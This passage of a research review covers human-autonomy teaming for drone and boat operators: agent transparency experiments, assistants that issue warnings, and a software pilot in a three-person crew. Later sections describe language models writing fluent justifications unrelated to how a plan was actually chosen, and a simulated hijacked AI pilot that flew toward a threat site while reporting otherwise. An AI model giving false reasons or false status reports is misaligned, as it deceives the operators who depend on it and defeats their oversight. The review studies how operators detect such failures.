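A low number of interventions can mean that the plans needed little correction or that people stopped looking for mistakes. The three specialists intervened 1.1 times on average and the fifteen other participants 0.3 times, and the specialists' plans scored higher, at 9.8 against 9.0. In a separate test, removing human verification cut plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9. The non-specialists, who were less able to judge a plan, therefore also checked less, in a system that depended on checking, although a comparison with three specialists is only suggestive.

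Icons had already largely freed Hale from memorising commands, as language models do. More usefully, language models can also take an order for which nobody has written a play. But she then has to check how the software interpreted her order, which also depends on her memory. If the model proposes sending Boat 2 round by the eastern buoy, the plan will read clearly, and she will reject it only if she remembers the shallow water. Formal rules help because she no longer has to check for anything they cover. She still has to notice what the plan leaves out, which is harder than spotting a mistake.

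Checking also takes time. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), a pilot study of robots that take apart electric-car batteries, people gave 14 instructions in plain language and approved every plan before it ran. They reported low workload, but getting from instruction to action took 198 seconds on average. That was faster than a manual reference of about 300 seconds and is acceptable for a battery on a bench, but Hale's boat would cover more than 1,200 of its 2,000 metres in the same time.

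Software may mishear an operator's spoken order. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) identifies rotor noise and differences in pronunciation as hazards, and tests the voice system in isolation under such conditions. A language model might correct a garbled phrase, but it might also accept a misheard place name and produce a sensible plan for the wrong location.

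Many of the newer systems have not yet been tested with working operators. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions with no human participants, and presents its implications for operators as hypotheses. For *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots judged clips of drones carrying out tasks. This showed which system they preferred, but not whether they would have remembered the order or caught a bad plan.

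### An assistant with no significant gain

An agent can also keep track of some things for the operator without being told to. NASA tested such an assistant in 2024, and the results should temper expectations. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten drone pilots to supervise four small simulated aircraft mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew two missions of about 15 minutes with the assistant and two without. In each pair, one mission involved a battery that drained abnormally fast, and the other involved worsening weather that affected all four aircraft. The assistant tracked the risk to the mission on a scale from 0 to 100, reported changes by chat, and recommended a play once the risk reached 50.

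The assistant produced no statistically significant gain in performance, workload or situation awareness. Workload averaged 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it. Situation awareness averaged 27.3 with it and 27.4 without it, on a scale with a maximum of 46. Trust didn't change significantly either.

The results for the pilots' actions were different. Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots responded to the failing battery, and most never noticed it. With the assistant, all ten responded. When the weather worsened, five acted without the assistant and all ten acted with it. The paper doesn't report a significance test for these counts, but the battery result is hard to attribute to chance. Eight pilots acted only with the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be 2 ×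 (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. For the weather, the same calculation gives about 0.06.

The standard measures could easily have missed this. Average response time includes only the pilots who responded, so a pilot who never noticed the battery doesn't raise the average. He may also rate his awareness as high because he doesn't know what he missed. The missions were also undemanding, so there was little workload to reduce.

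*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) found a similar pattern with an agent that advised the operator of several drones on what to do next. Operators searched significantly more of the area with its advice (p = 0.002), but their workload didn't differ significantly. Reminders may improve performance without making the work feel easier.

NASA's experimenters scripted the events and the warnings, so the assistant was always right. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before one arrived. We can't tell from this whether the pilots would have rejected a bad recommendation.

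### When the aid fails

An assistant that monitors the batteries gives the pilot less reason to watch them. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that this could lower situation awareness even as the warnings raise it, which might be why the average stayed the same. When the assistant stops working, the pilot loses the warnings and has also stopped watching the batteries.

Suppose that Hale, working alone, remembers 80 percent of her tasks, and that an agent reading the chat catches 95 percent. On an ordinary night, she completes more tasks by leaving everything to the agent than by working alone. If she also keeps trying to remember them herself, and she and the agent fail independently, they miss only 1 percent (0.20 × 0.05). If the agent crashes, she can still complete 80 percent if she has been keeping track of her tasks, but otherwise she may not know what they were.

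To measure this drawback, researchers would have to switch the aid off partway through a mission and compare the operators with others who never had it. NASA's study came close, since some pilots used the assistant in the morning and worked without it in the afternoon, but Dulchinos and colleagues don't report those pilots' results separately. The pilots also had fresh training in between and knew that the assistant was gone. Hale might not know if the Task Manager's agent stopped reading the chat at 02:09. Her list would still show the tasks it had found by then, in the right order and colours, but not the request to identify the boat. A line at the top giving the time of the last message the agent had read would at least show her that she needed to go back to the chat.

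## Agents that explain their plans: the transparency experiments

The NASA pilots never had to reject bad advice, because the experimenters made their assistant right every time. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. They gave people an agent that recommended the wrong plan three times in eight, and varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed.

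### What an agent can show

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort the information an agent can give into three levels, modelled on Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. In their SAT model, level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its forecast of what will happen, including any uncertainty. Later experimenters often treated uncertainty as a separate addition, as in the table, which covers one recommendation on Hale's console.

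| Level | What the agent shows | What Hale would see at 02:13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state and plan | Send Boat 1 to the unidentified boat. Keep Boat 2 at the pier. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Boat 1 is the faster boat. Speed counts most in this choice and fuel least. |
| 3 | Its forecast | Boat 1 will have the contact on camera at 02:15. The southern channel will be empty until 02:25. |
| 3, with uncertainty | What it doesn't know, and what it assumes instead | The swell off the pier is unknown. The plan assumes that it won't slow Boat 1. |

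Suppose a mechanic has radioed that Boat 1's engine is overheating, and nobody has told the agent. At level 1, Hale has to work out for herself whether the engine affects the plan. At level 2, she can see that the agent chose Boat 1 for its speed, so the mechanic's message gives her reason to doubt the recommendation. The explanation helps because it lets her check the agent's assumption against what she knows.

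Operators do not have to work through the levels in order. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator who is short of time may need only the plan and the forecast. They also expected that showing more information would increase workload, because operators would have more to read, unless the display combined the information well.

### Trusting more and trusting better

Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and the two have separate rates. They did not expect it to raise trust in every case, because an operator who learns from the display that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less.

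If an agent makes 80 recommendations and is right five times in eight, 50 are good and 30 are bad. An operator who accepts them all makes 50 correct decisions, or 62.5 percent. If she instead accepts 90 percent of the good recommendations and rejects 70 percent of the bad ones, she makes 45 + 21 = 66 correct decisions.

Correct decisions = (0.625 × 0.90) + (0.375 × 0.70) = 0.825, or 82.5%

Now suppose that the agent's explanations become more persuasive, and she accepts 98 percent of the good advice but rejects only 40 percent of the bad. She makes only 61 correct decisions, or 76 percent. Ordinary measures of trust, including questionnaires, would still show an improvement, because she now accepts 67 recommendations instead of 54.

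### Plan A or plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested whether transparency improves the two rates. College students directed six simulated vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and at sea. For every mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. The students had about two minutes to choose, while messages came in about things like the weather, patrols and the commander's intent. In three missions out of eight, the messages contained information the agent didn't have that made plan B the better choice.

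Every student did eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight that also included a forecast and its uncertainty. The reasoning appeared as text and as a pie chart whose wedges showed how much weight the agent had given to factors such as speed and sensor coverage. A wedge turned translucent if the agent was uncertain about that factor.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates used for the second and third columns below. The last two columns are calculated from these rates in the same way as before.

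| What the agent showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions overall | Recommendations accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning, forecast and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

The students made far more correct decisions with the complete display, although they accepted almost the same share of the agent's recommendations with every display. They improved by relying on the agent in the right missions. Their rated trust in the agent's decisions also rose, but that rating alone would not have shown what had improved.

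The agent's reasoning helped with both kinds of mission. The forecast and its uncertainty helped almost entirely with the bad plans. The rate of rejecting bad plans rose by 14 points, while the rate of accepting good ones rose by two. Bhaskara's explanation is that the uncertainty information encouraged the students to question the agent. That is plausible, but the students saw the forecast and the uncertainty together, so the result can't separate their effects.

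Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe the same experiment less favourably. They write that the third level had a minimal effect on performance once students could see the reasoning. This fits the rate for good plans but not the rate for bad plans, for which Bhaskara reports a significant improvement. The disagreement matters because an operator who accepts a bad plan may leave the pier undefended.

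Neither workload nor response time rose with transparency. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which better performance had come with higher workload and slower decisions.

Each student saw only three bad plans at each level, so a single lapse changed that student's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. Averaging over many students reduces this noise, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well any one student had calibrated their trust.

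### The follow-up and the question of time

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the task with college students and separated the forecast from the uncertainty. Their least transparent condition already included reasoning, the second added a forecast, and the third added uncertainty as well. The agent was again wrong three times in eight.

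They also rebuilt the display. In the first experiment, the pie charts for the two plans were one above the other, so the students had to compare them wedge by wedge, and the students made little use of the map. The new version used a tool Air Force researchers had designed for comparing plans. It had separate vertical scales for time, sensor coverage, fuel and vehicle capability, with the most important on the left. Each plan appeared as a circle on every scale, and a higher circle meant a better result. If Boat 1's circle was well above Boat 2's for time and slightly below it for fuel, Hale could see the trade-off at a glance.

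Students accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones with the complete display than with reasoning alone. Their rated workload didn't rise, but this time they took significantly longer to decide.

The two experiments conflict on response time, possibly for several reasons. The complete display in the follow-up had more to read, including sentences about what the agent didn't know. The experiments also compared different steps, since the first began with a bare plan and the second with a plan and its reasoning. And Mercado and colleagues found no significant delay, but there may still have been a small one. It is safer to design for the follow-up's result, because extra text almost always takes extra time to read. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) mentions another experiment with a similar result,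 in which Helldin and colleagues showed people how accurate and how uncertain a classifier's sensors were. People classified targets more accurately, but they took longer and reported more workload.

Decisions can slow without workload rising, because students who can take an extra ten seconds need not feel any busier. Hale may not have ten seconds to spare, since the boat off the pier covers about 62 metres in that time. Under a hard deadline, she would either feel the extra reading as workload or skip it. Her console could show the plan and forecast first and keep the reasoning one click away, as Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 for urgent decisions. In 2017, Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested the idea.

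As with Fern and colleagues' camera aids, the students' opinions were a poor guide to how well they performed. They found the interface most usable, and trusted the agent's suggestions most, when it showed the forecast without the uncertainty. They made their best decisions when it also showed the uncertainty, although they found that version the least usable.

### How to show uncertainty, and where it comes from

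People read probabilities badly, particularly near the ends of the scale, which makes it hard for an agent to convey uncertainty with them. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks small, although it cuts the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges instead of single figures, pictures instead of numbers, and special training for extreme values. In an air-traffic task they describe, coloured limits around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability, even when the system explained the logic behind it.

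They also advise showing military outcomes as a chance of success rather than failure, because people who face a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. This advice needs some care, because "90 percent chance of protecting the pier" could reassure Hale when "10 percent chance of losing it" would make her call the captain. Both statements are true, and the console has room to show them together.

A display can show uncertainty by fading an icon. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an icon represented something hostile or friendly. The icon was more degraded when the classification was less certain. People did better with the degraded icons alone than when a probability appeared beside them. The follow-up to Mercado's experiment also changed how symbols looked to show uncertainty. A vehicle became fainter on the map if the agent was unsure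 what the vehicle could do, and a plan's circle became hollow if the plan's result on that scale was uncertain.

To decide how to respond to uncertainty, the operator needs to know its source, which a faint icon doesn't show. In the follow-up, yellow text level with the hollow circle stated what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, the agent had no information on how long a search would take and assumed that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly. Cha and colleagues conclude that marking an outcome as uncertain can be useful without a number, especially if the agent can give the reason.

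Hale can act on a warning if the agent explains why it is uncertain. If it reports "swell unknown, calm water assumed" instead of only "arrival time uncertain," she can look out the window to check the swell. If it is unsure whether the captain would accept an empty southern channel, she can telephone him. With only the label "fishing boat, 92 percent," she has nothing to check.

Designers can also put too much information into one symbol. De Visser and colleagues used panels, positions and colours to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues doubted that operators would remember all the combinations, since some looked nearly identical. Rovira and colleagues used a simpler scheme that coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. With this scheme, people's performance dropped less when the task became demanding.

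Like the classifier's 92 percent, these displays show only uncertainty within the agent's model, so they can't flag the overheating engine. Similarly, in Mercado's experiment, the agent went wrong because it had never received certain messages, so the uncertainty display can't have pointed to them. The display probably made the students more willing to look for a reason to disagree.

### When the extra detail did harm

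In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, described by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw both, along with how old the information was, such as one hour, but could not use this extra fact.

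In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw the agent's reason for its recommendation chose better and accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Also showing the age of the report eliminated the gain. Participants reported more trust in the two conditions where they did worse.

The age of a fog report should be useful because fog can clear in an hour. But RoboLeader gave no indication of what the age implied, so participants could read "1 hour" either as a reason for doubt or as further evidence that its plan was well researched. Hale could misread "tide data: 70 minutes old" in the same way. "The tide has probably turned, so the channel may be too shallow for Boat 1" takes longer to read but leaves her less to interpret.

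In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and the benefit of the explanations largely disappeared. The explanations also seemed to hurt participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Explanations may be most useful to operators who have no other way to check the plan, and may make complacent operators less likely to check it.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The researchers divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw only the robot's status, the second also saw the terrain features that influenced it, and the third saw all of this plus a forecast with uncertainty. The researchers predicted that each addition would improve situation awareness, but they found no significant difference. Trust rose only in the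 second group.

The team then redesigned the display around simple icons and had every participant try all the versions. This time, forecasts improved people's understanding of the robot and their ability to predict what it would do, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effects were modest. Eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with the display, was 0.06 to 0.07 for situation awareness and about 0.10 for trust.

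Showing uncertainty helped the students with two plans but not these participants, perhaps because their tasks differed. The students could act on a doubt by choosing plan B. These participants watched the robot and answered questions about it while looking out for threats. They had no plan to reject, so a faint square only gave them more to interpret.

### How strong the evidence is

Bhaskara reviewed five sets of experiments, including those on the two plans, the convoy and the squad robot. She found that showing people an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but showing them more than that did not reliably help and sometimes made performance worse. She also pointed out that none of the five had tested whether explanations give people a more accurate picture of how the agent operates, which is how they are supposed to work. Only one had measured situation awareness.

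Later evidence has not settled whether transparency improves performance. A 2020 review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson concluded that the link was still uncertain, according to *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Xu and colleagues found a clear benefit in their own experiment, in which 22 students worked with an assistant that recommended uncrewed vehicles and a system that kept a ship on its path. Showing the reasoning raised accuracy from about 75 to 82 percent and lowered workload from 42 to 36 points on the NASA-TLX. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, which excludes variation due to other factors and stable differences between people, were 0.39 for accuracy and 0.46 for workload.

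Those are large effects, and the fall in workload is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had expected in 2014. But the more transparent displays did some of the students' work for them, so it would be surprising if they had not helped. Students in both conditions had the formulas that the vehicle assistant used, and in the more transparent condition the assistant also showed the worked calculation. The ship system similarly analysed the abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis. The results are a good reason to build such displays, but weak evidence that understanding an agent's reasons improves decisions.

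*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped operators when the automation ran individual components of the plant, but the benefit did not reappear when the automation took over whole procedures and had its own agent displays. The paper therefore warns against assuming that the principle extends to agents. Hale's planner is much closer to the second kind of automation than to the first.

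Developers have fairly good reason to make agents explain their reasoning, but the value of also showing uncertainty depends on whether the operator can do anything about it.

### What two plans and a steady error rate leave out

Most participants in these experiments were students, and they had only two options. Whenever plan A was wrong, plan B was right, so anyone who rejected a bad plan ended up with a good one. Chen and colleagues' table of possible outcomes includes a case that this design rules out, in which the operator rightly overrides the agent but then makes a different mistake. For example, Hale might rightly reject Boat 1 but then send Boat 2 over the shallows by the eastern buoy.

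The agent's reliability was also fixed. It was wrong three times in eight, and a commander would be unlikely to buy a planner that unreliable. If Hale's agent were right 95 percent of the time, and she still accepted 90 percent of its good plans and rejected 70 percent of its bad ones, she would make (0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.70) = 89 percent correct decisions. Accepting every plan would give her 95 percent. Her way of reviewing plans, which raised her accuracy by 20 percentage points with the less reliable agent, would now lower it by six.

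Checking produces more correct decisions than blind acceptance only while this holds, where p is the share of the agent's plans that are good.

p / (1 − p) < share of bad plans rejected / share of good plans rejected

With Hale's rates the right-hand side is 0.70 / 0.10 = 7, so checking helps only while the agent is right less than 87.5 percent of the time. For Mercado's students, the limit was about 70 percent when they saw only the plan and about 88 percent with the complete display. Transparency would therefore make their judgement useful alongside a much more accurate agent, if their rates stayed the same with that agent. That is doubtful, because people who meet an error once a month probably look less carefully than people who meet three errors in every eight missions.

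With the 95 percent agent, Hale's checking is still worthwhile if accepting a bad plan does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is surely the case at the pier.

A less visible limit is that Mercado's experiment never showed the students a bad plan supported by a false reason. Bhaskara points out that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. This matters because explanations can persuade people as well as inform them. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report an experiment by Zhou and Chen in which showing people how a machine-learning algorithm worked made them more willing to accept its results, which is a benefit only when the results are right.

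Language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a fluent justification that played no part in producing the plan. If Hale asks why the model chose Boat 1, "because it is the faster boat" may be false, or true but not the reason for the choice. People with the least expertise are the least able to tell, and in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study of a language-model planner, non-specialists already corrected fewer plans than specialists did. A safer console would take the times, distances and fuel figures from the route planner's calculations and use the language model only to put them into words. A proper test would pair some good plans with bad reasons and some bad plans with convincing ones, then count how often people accepted each.

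### Explanations in both directions

In all the plan-choice missions, the agent learned nothing when a student rejected plan A, so it could make the same mistake for the same reason in the next mission. In 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the SAT model so that the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations with the agent, and each keeps the other informed about who is doing which task. The person can directly change the agent's decision process, while the agent can only try to influence the person's by offering information.

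The new model also treats the three levels as connected. A change of plan alters the reasons and the expected outcome, and if a forecast proves wrong, the agent should reconsider its plan. When Hale enters "Boat 1: engine overheating", the agent should lower its estimate of the boat's speed, move the expected arrival from 02:15 to 02:18, and perhaps recommend Boat 2. Because she has corrected the reason and not just the recommendation, the agent won't send Boat 1 on the next urgent errand either.

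People also need to correct an agent's mistakes about what they are doing. Cha and colleagues describe a later study of the squad robot in which the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle and the robot mistook this for a reaction to enemy fire. If the robot displays what it infers the soldiers are doing, they can see the mistake, and if they can also reply, they can stop it from running for cover.

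Agents that can converse have become much easier to build since 2018. One recent robot uses language models to negotiate aloud with a person over who does which jobs. It raised the success rate by 50 percent over a language model alone, and more than three quarters of participants preferred it. But dialogue can distract people from other work. In an experiment funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, people found robots that both gave and asked for information more likeable and more intelligent than less interactive ones, but missed more targets when working with the more interactive robots. If Hale's planner asks about the engine while she is comparing the camera picture with the label, she may answer promptly but fail to make the identification.

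## Autonomous agents as crew members: two team experiments

When Hale's planner asks her about an overheating engine, it is still working on a task she gave it. She could instead give an agent a standing duty at the start of the shift, such as using both boats to identify anything that approaches the pier. At 02:11 it would send Boat 1 without an order and tell her it was doing so. In 2019 Frost compared this arrangement with one in which the agent waits for orders. Researchers in Arizona had already gone further by making software the pilot in a three-member drone crew.

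### Handing out tasks or dividing the work

The 24 participants in Frost's experiment, who also rated the Task Manager, each worked with a teammate at a station for controlling several simulated vehicles. The teammate was human for twelve participants and autonomous for the other twelve. Each participant did four half-hour missions defending a base, one simpler and one more complex under each of two team structures. In the operator-driven structure, which is supervisory control, the participant was in charge of all the work and delegated tasks to the teammate. In the role-driven structure, each member had standing responsibilities.

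Teams with standing roles did better on every measure of team performance and had a lower workload. One likely reason is that delegating takes effort. If ten tasks in half an hour suit the agent, and Hale needs 15 seconds to hand over each one, she spends two and a half minutes giving out work. Each task also waits until she notices it. Standing roles remove the handover and the wait for any event that clearly belongs to somebody. They help less with the swimmer at 02:16, who is neither a boat nor an intruder at the fence, because Hale and the agent might each leave the swimmer to the other.

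Teams performed equally well with human and autonomous teammates, but this result is weaker than the one about roles. Every participant tried both structures, so Frost could compare each person's performance in both. To compare the teammates, Frost used two separate groups of twelve. Groups that small have an 80 percent chance of revealing a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large. The autonomous teammate could have been somewhat worse without the difference showing in the results.

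Human pairs communicated more, and participants rated the human teammate higher for trust and reliability. If the two kinds of teammate were equally good, people trusted the autonomous one too little. But a team's score doesn't separate its members' contributions. Participants may have made up for the autonomous teammate's mistakes, in which case they were right to trust it less. To find out, an experimenter has to score the agent separately from the team, as the Arizona researchers did.

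### Three people who each know something different

Nancy Cooke's group at Arizona State University had studied all-human drone crews for years before it brought in software. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, found that a heavier workload affected a crew's performance but that seating its members in different places did not. They also tested five expert teams, several of which learned the job unusually fast. Unlike the other crews, the experts had a long history of working together over a network, for example in online video games. The group concluded that researchers should pay more attention to how a crew coordinates and less to what its members know.

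The crew flies one simulated aircraft past a series of targets and photographs them, in missions of up to 40 minutes. The members have to talk to each other because none of them has all the facts. The navigator has the flight plan and the speed and altitude limits at each target. The photographer knows what speed and altitude the camera needs. The pilot controls the aircraft but can't set it up for the picture without hearing from both of them. Only the photographer can judge whether the picture is good, so the crew doesn't know whether to move on or try again until the photographer tells the pilot.

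A good crew therefore exchanges messages in a fixed order for each target. The navigator gives the information, the pilot and photographer negotiate, and the photographer reports the result. The experimenters also introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission, which the crew could deal with only if the news reached the right people in time.

Each of the three needs to know only part of what the others know. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, favour a theory in which teammates have compatible rather than identical pictures of the situation and pass on only what a colleague can use. The pilot needs the altitude for the bridge but not the shutter speed. Similarly, an agent that looks after the batteries can tell Hale that Aircraft 2 has to land by 02:25 and leave the other seven batteries off her screen.

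### Software in the pilot's seat

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking, including memory retrieval and skill learning. The pilot had a vocabulary of 58,000 words and could handle some misspellings. It still misunderstood much of what its crewmates typed, so the experimenters gave them a template to follow.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the main test, which was later published as a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018). Thirty crews each flew five missions, with students as navigator and photographer. The pilot was the software in ten crews, another student new to the job in ten, and in the remaining ten a trained researcher who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moment.

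| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Trained researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Average number of status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

On the main measure, team score, crews with the software pilot didn't differ significantly from crews with novice pilots. But the software's own score, which lost points for alarms, warnings and straying off course or out of sequence, was significantly below the novices'. Its crews were also less efficient at the targets. The efficiency score deducts a point for each second near the target and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap between software and novice crews is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at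 every target, or one more bad or missed photograph in every four or five targets.

So the teams scored equally even though their pilots did not perform equally well, a possibility that Frost's results leave open. The team score gave most weight to the rate of good photographs, and a crew could maintain that rate with a pilot who flew untidily.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple programs as partners, the software pilot had scored 889, well above the human average. With people in the other two seats, it scored 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, since the laboratory had rewritten its simulator before the experiment. But a developer who had looked only at the test runs would have thought the pilot ready, so anyone who buys an agent for a crew should ask what partners it was tested with.

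In four of the 50 missions with the software pilot, it stopped responding to its crewmates, even when they wrote clearly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. This is reasonable for studying how crews communicate but generous for measuring how useful the pilot was, because a commander would count a silent pilot as a failure. The main result probably still holds, because if the four estimates were close to the average, replacing them with zeros would lower the team score only from 293 to about 270. Even so, Hale would not want a pilot that stopped answering in about one mission in twelve.

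### Telling people before they ask

The crews with a trained researcher did best on every measure in the table. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to how the researcher handled information. They distinguish between pushing information (giving it to a teammate who hasn't asked) and pulling it (asking for it). *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) equates effective communication in this task with each member anticipating what the others will need and pushing it to them.

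Asking takes time, and an earlier experiment in the same laboratory shows roughly how much. It compared ten crews who talked over headsets with ten who typed. A typed message waited 10.5 seconds on average before its recipient opened it. The pilot therefore learns of a good picture about ten seconds after the photographer sends an unprompted report. If the pilot has to ask first, the question and the reply each wait to be opened, which adds up to about 21 seconds, plus typing time. Across the crews, those with shorter delays tended to score higher.

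Asking also requires knowing that there is something to ask about. A pilot can ask for the altitude at the next target because there is always an altitude, but nobody asks whether headquarters has just added a target. In the main experiment, with the researcher in the pilot's seat, the odds of getting past a roadblock were about four times those with a novice and about seven times those with the software.

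The software could detect when it needed something, but not what its crewmates needed or when. Its silence seems to have spread to the rest of the crew, because crews with the software volunteered fewer status updates than the others and repeated their requests more often. In crews with human pilots, questions about other members' status became rarer as the missions went on, falling from 14.2 to 7.4 in the novice crews, which suggests that people had learned to supply the answers in advance. In the software crews, they stayed between five and six. These counts suggest that the software crews asked fewer questions than the others from the start and never developed the habit of volunteering information. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as pulling information more than they pushed it, which fits the counts less well.

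*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) calls this influence of one member on the rest "entrainment", and measures it by how regularly a crew's pattern of messages repeats. Crews with software were rigid, novice crews were erratic, and the researcher's crews were in between, with scores of 52, 34 and 47 percent respectively in one sample crew of each type. Some of the rigidity was silence, since a crew in which nobody writes for five minutes counts as perfectly regular. It is plausible that good crews are moderately stable, but the idea would be more useful if someone could explain in advance why 47 percent is right and 52 percent is too high.

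The evidence that volunteering information helps crews is good but not conclusive. Crews that volunteered more information did better, but a crew that is doing well also has more time to write messages. The crews with the researcher as pilot are better evidence, because the experimenters decided how that pilot would communicate. But the researcher was also the best at flying the aircraft, and some of the gain must come from that. An experiment with two equally skilled pilots, only one of whom volunteered information, would separate the effect of communication from that of flying skill.

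An agent should not volunteer everything, either. People who worked with talkative robots missed more targets, and a crew member who reports every battery reading is nearly as unhelpful as one who reports nothing. A sensible rule for Hale's agent would be to tell her anything she would otherwise have to ask for before her next decision, and anything that makes her current plan wrong. The agent can follow this rule only if its developers give it a description of her job as well as its own.

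### What people expect of a software colleague

Before the software was ready, the group tested whether people behave differently merely because they believe a crewmate is a machine. All 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, but the experimenters told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was a computer.

Team scores were almost identical, at 259 for crews who expected a human pilot and 256 for crews who believed the pilot was a computer. People who believed the pilot was a computer agreed more strongly that it was a good team member and that they would like to work with it again. According to the 2019 paper, they also planned less and processed targets less efficiently. Their crews made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews, which Cooke and colleagues interpreted as a wish to control the machine. The evidence for that interpretation is weak,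 because the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

It is also unclear how many people believed the pilot was not human. When the experimenters asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 percent of those who had been told it was not said yes. People could easily guess the truth from the question, so the share who had suspected it before being asked may be much lower.

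Frost's participants trusted the human teammate more, while these students preferred the pilot they thought was a computer. Perhaps the students expected little of a computer and were pleasantly surprised when it wrote like a person. If so, their preference reflects how far the pilot exceeded their expectations, and it would fade once people expected more.

### When the pilot fails or lies

The 2019 paper also reports a later experiment on how crews cope with failures. Twenty crews flew ten missions over two sessions. A trained experimenter played the software pilot, using a limited vocabulary, so that every crew met the same faults. Sometimes a display lost its information, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. Near the end of the final mission, the experimenters simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew the aircraft to a known threat site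 while claiming otherwise.

The crews got better at overcoming display faults as the missions went on, but worse at overcoming the pilot's failures. They dealt poorly with the cyber-attack. When a display fails, crew members can see that information is missing and ask one another for it. A pilot that has misunderstood an order still sounds normal, and a hijacked one sends reassuring messages. Members of one low-scoring crew wrote to each other much less during the attack than during the display fault they had overcome, and the photographer may never have noticed the attack.

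The crew needed a second source of information there, because the false information came from the pilot and more communication with the pilot would not have helped. If an agent is in charge of Hale's boats, the positions on her live map should come from radar or the boats' own transmitters, so she can see Boat 1 leaving the pier while the agent reports that it is on station.

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues measured 30 crews' trust in an AI pilot before and after four missions with similar faults. A person again played the pilot, following a script in which it never volunteered information. Trust in the pilot fell, which was reasonable given that it had malfunctioned and then been hijacked. Continued high trust would have been more worrying. Yet the navigators volunteered more information to the pilot in the faulty missions than before,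 so people can keep helping a teammate they trust less.

Volunteering information was associated with higher trust between the two humans but not with trust in the AI. None of the participants worked with an agent that kept them informed, so this doesn't show that people wouldn't appreciate one. The faults also began only after the first mission, so their effects can't be separated from those of experience, and the paper is inconsistent about whether trust between the humans rose or fell.

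### What a laboratory role leaves out

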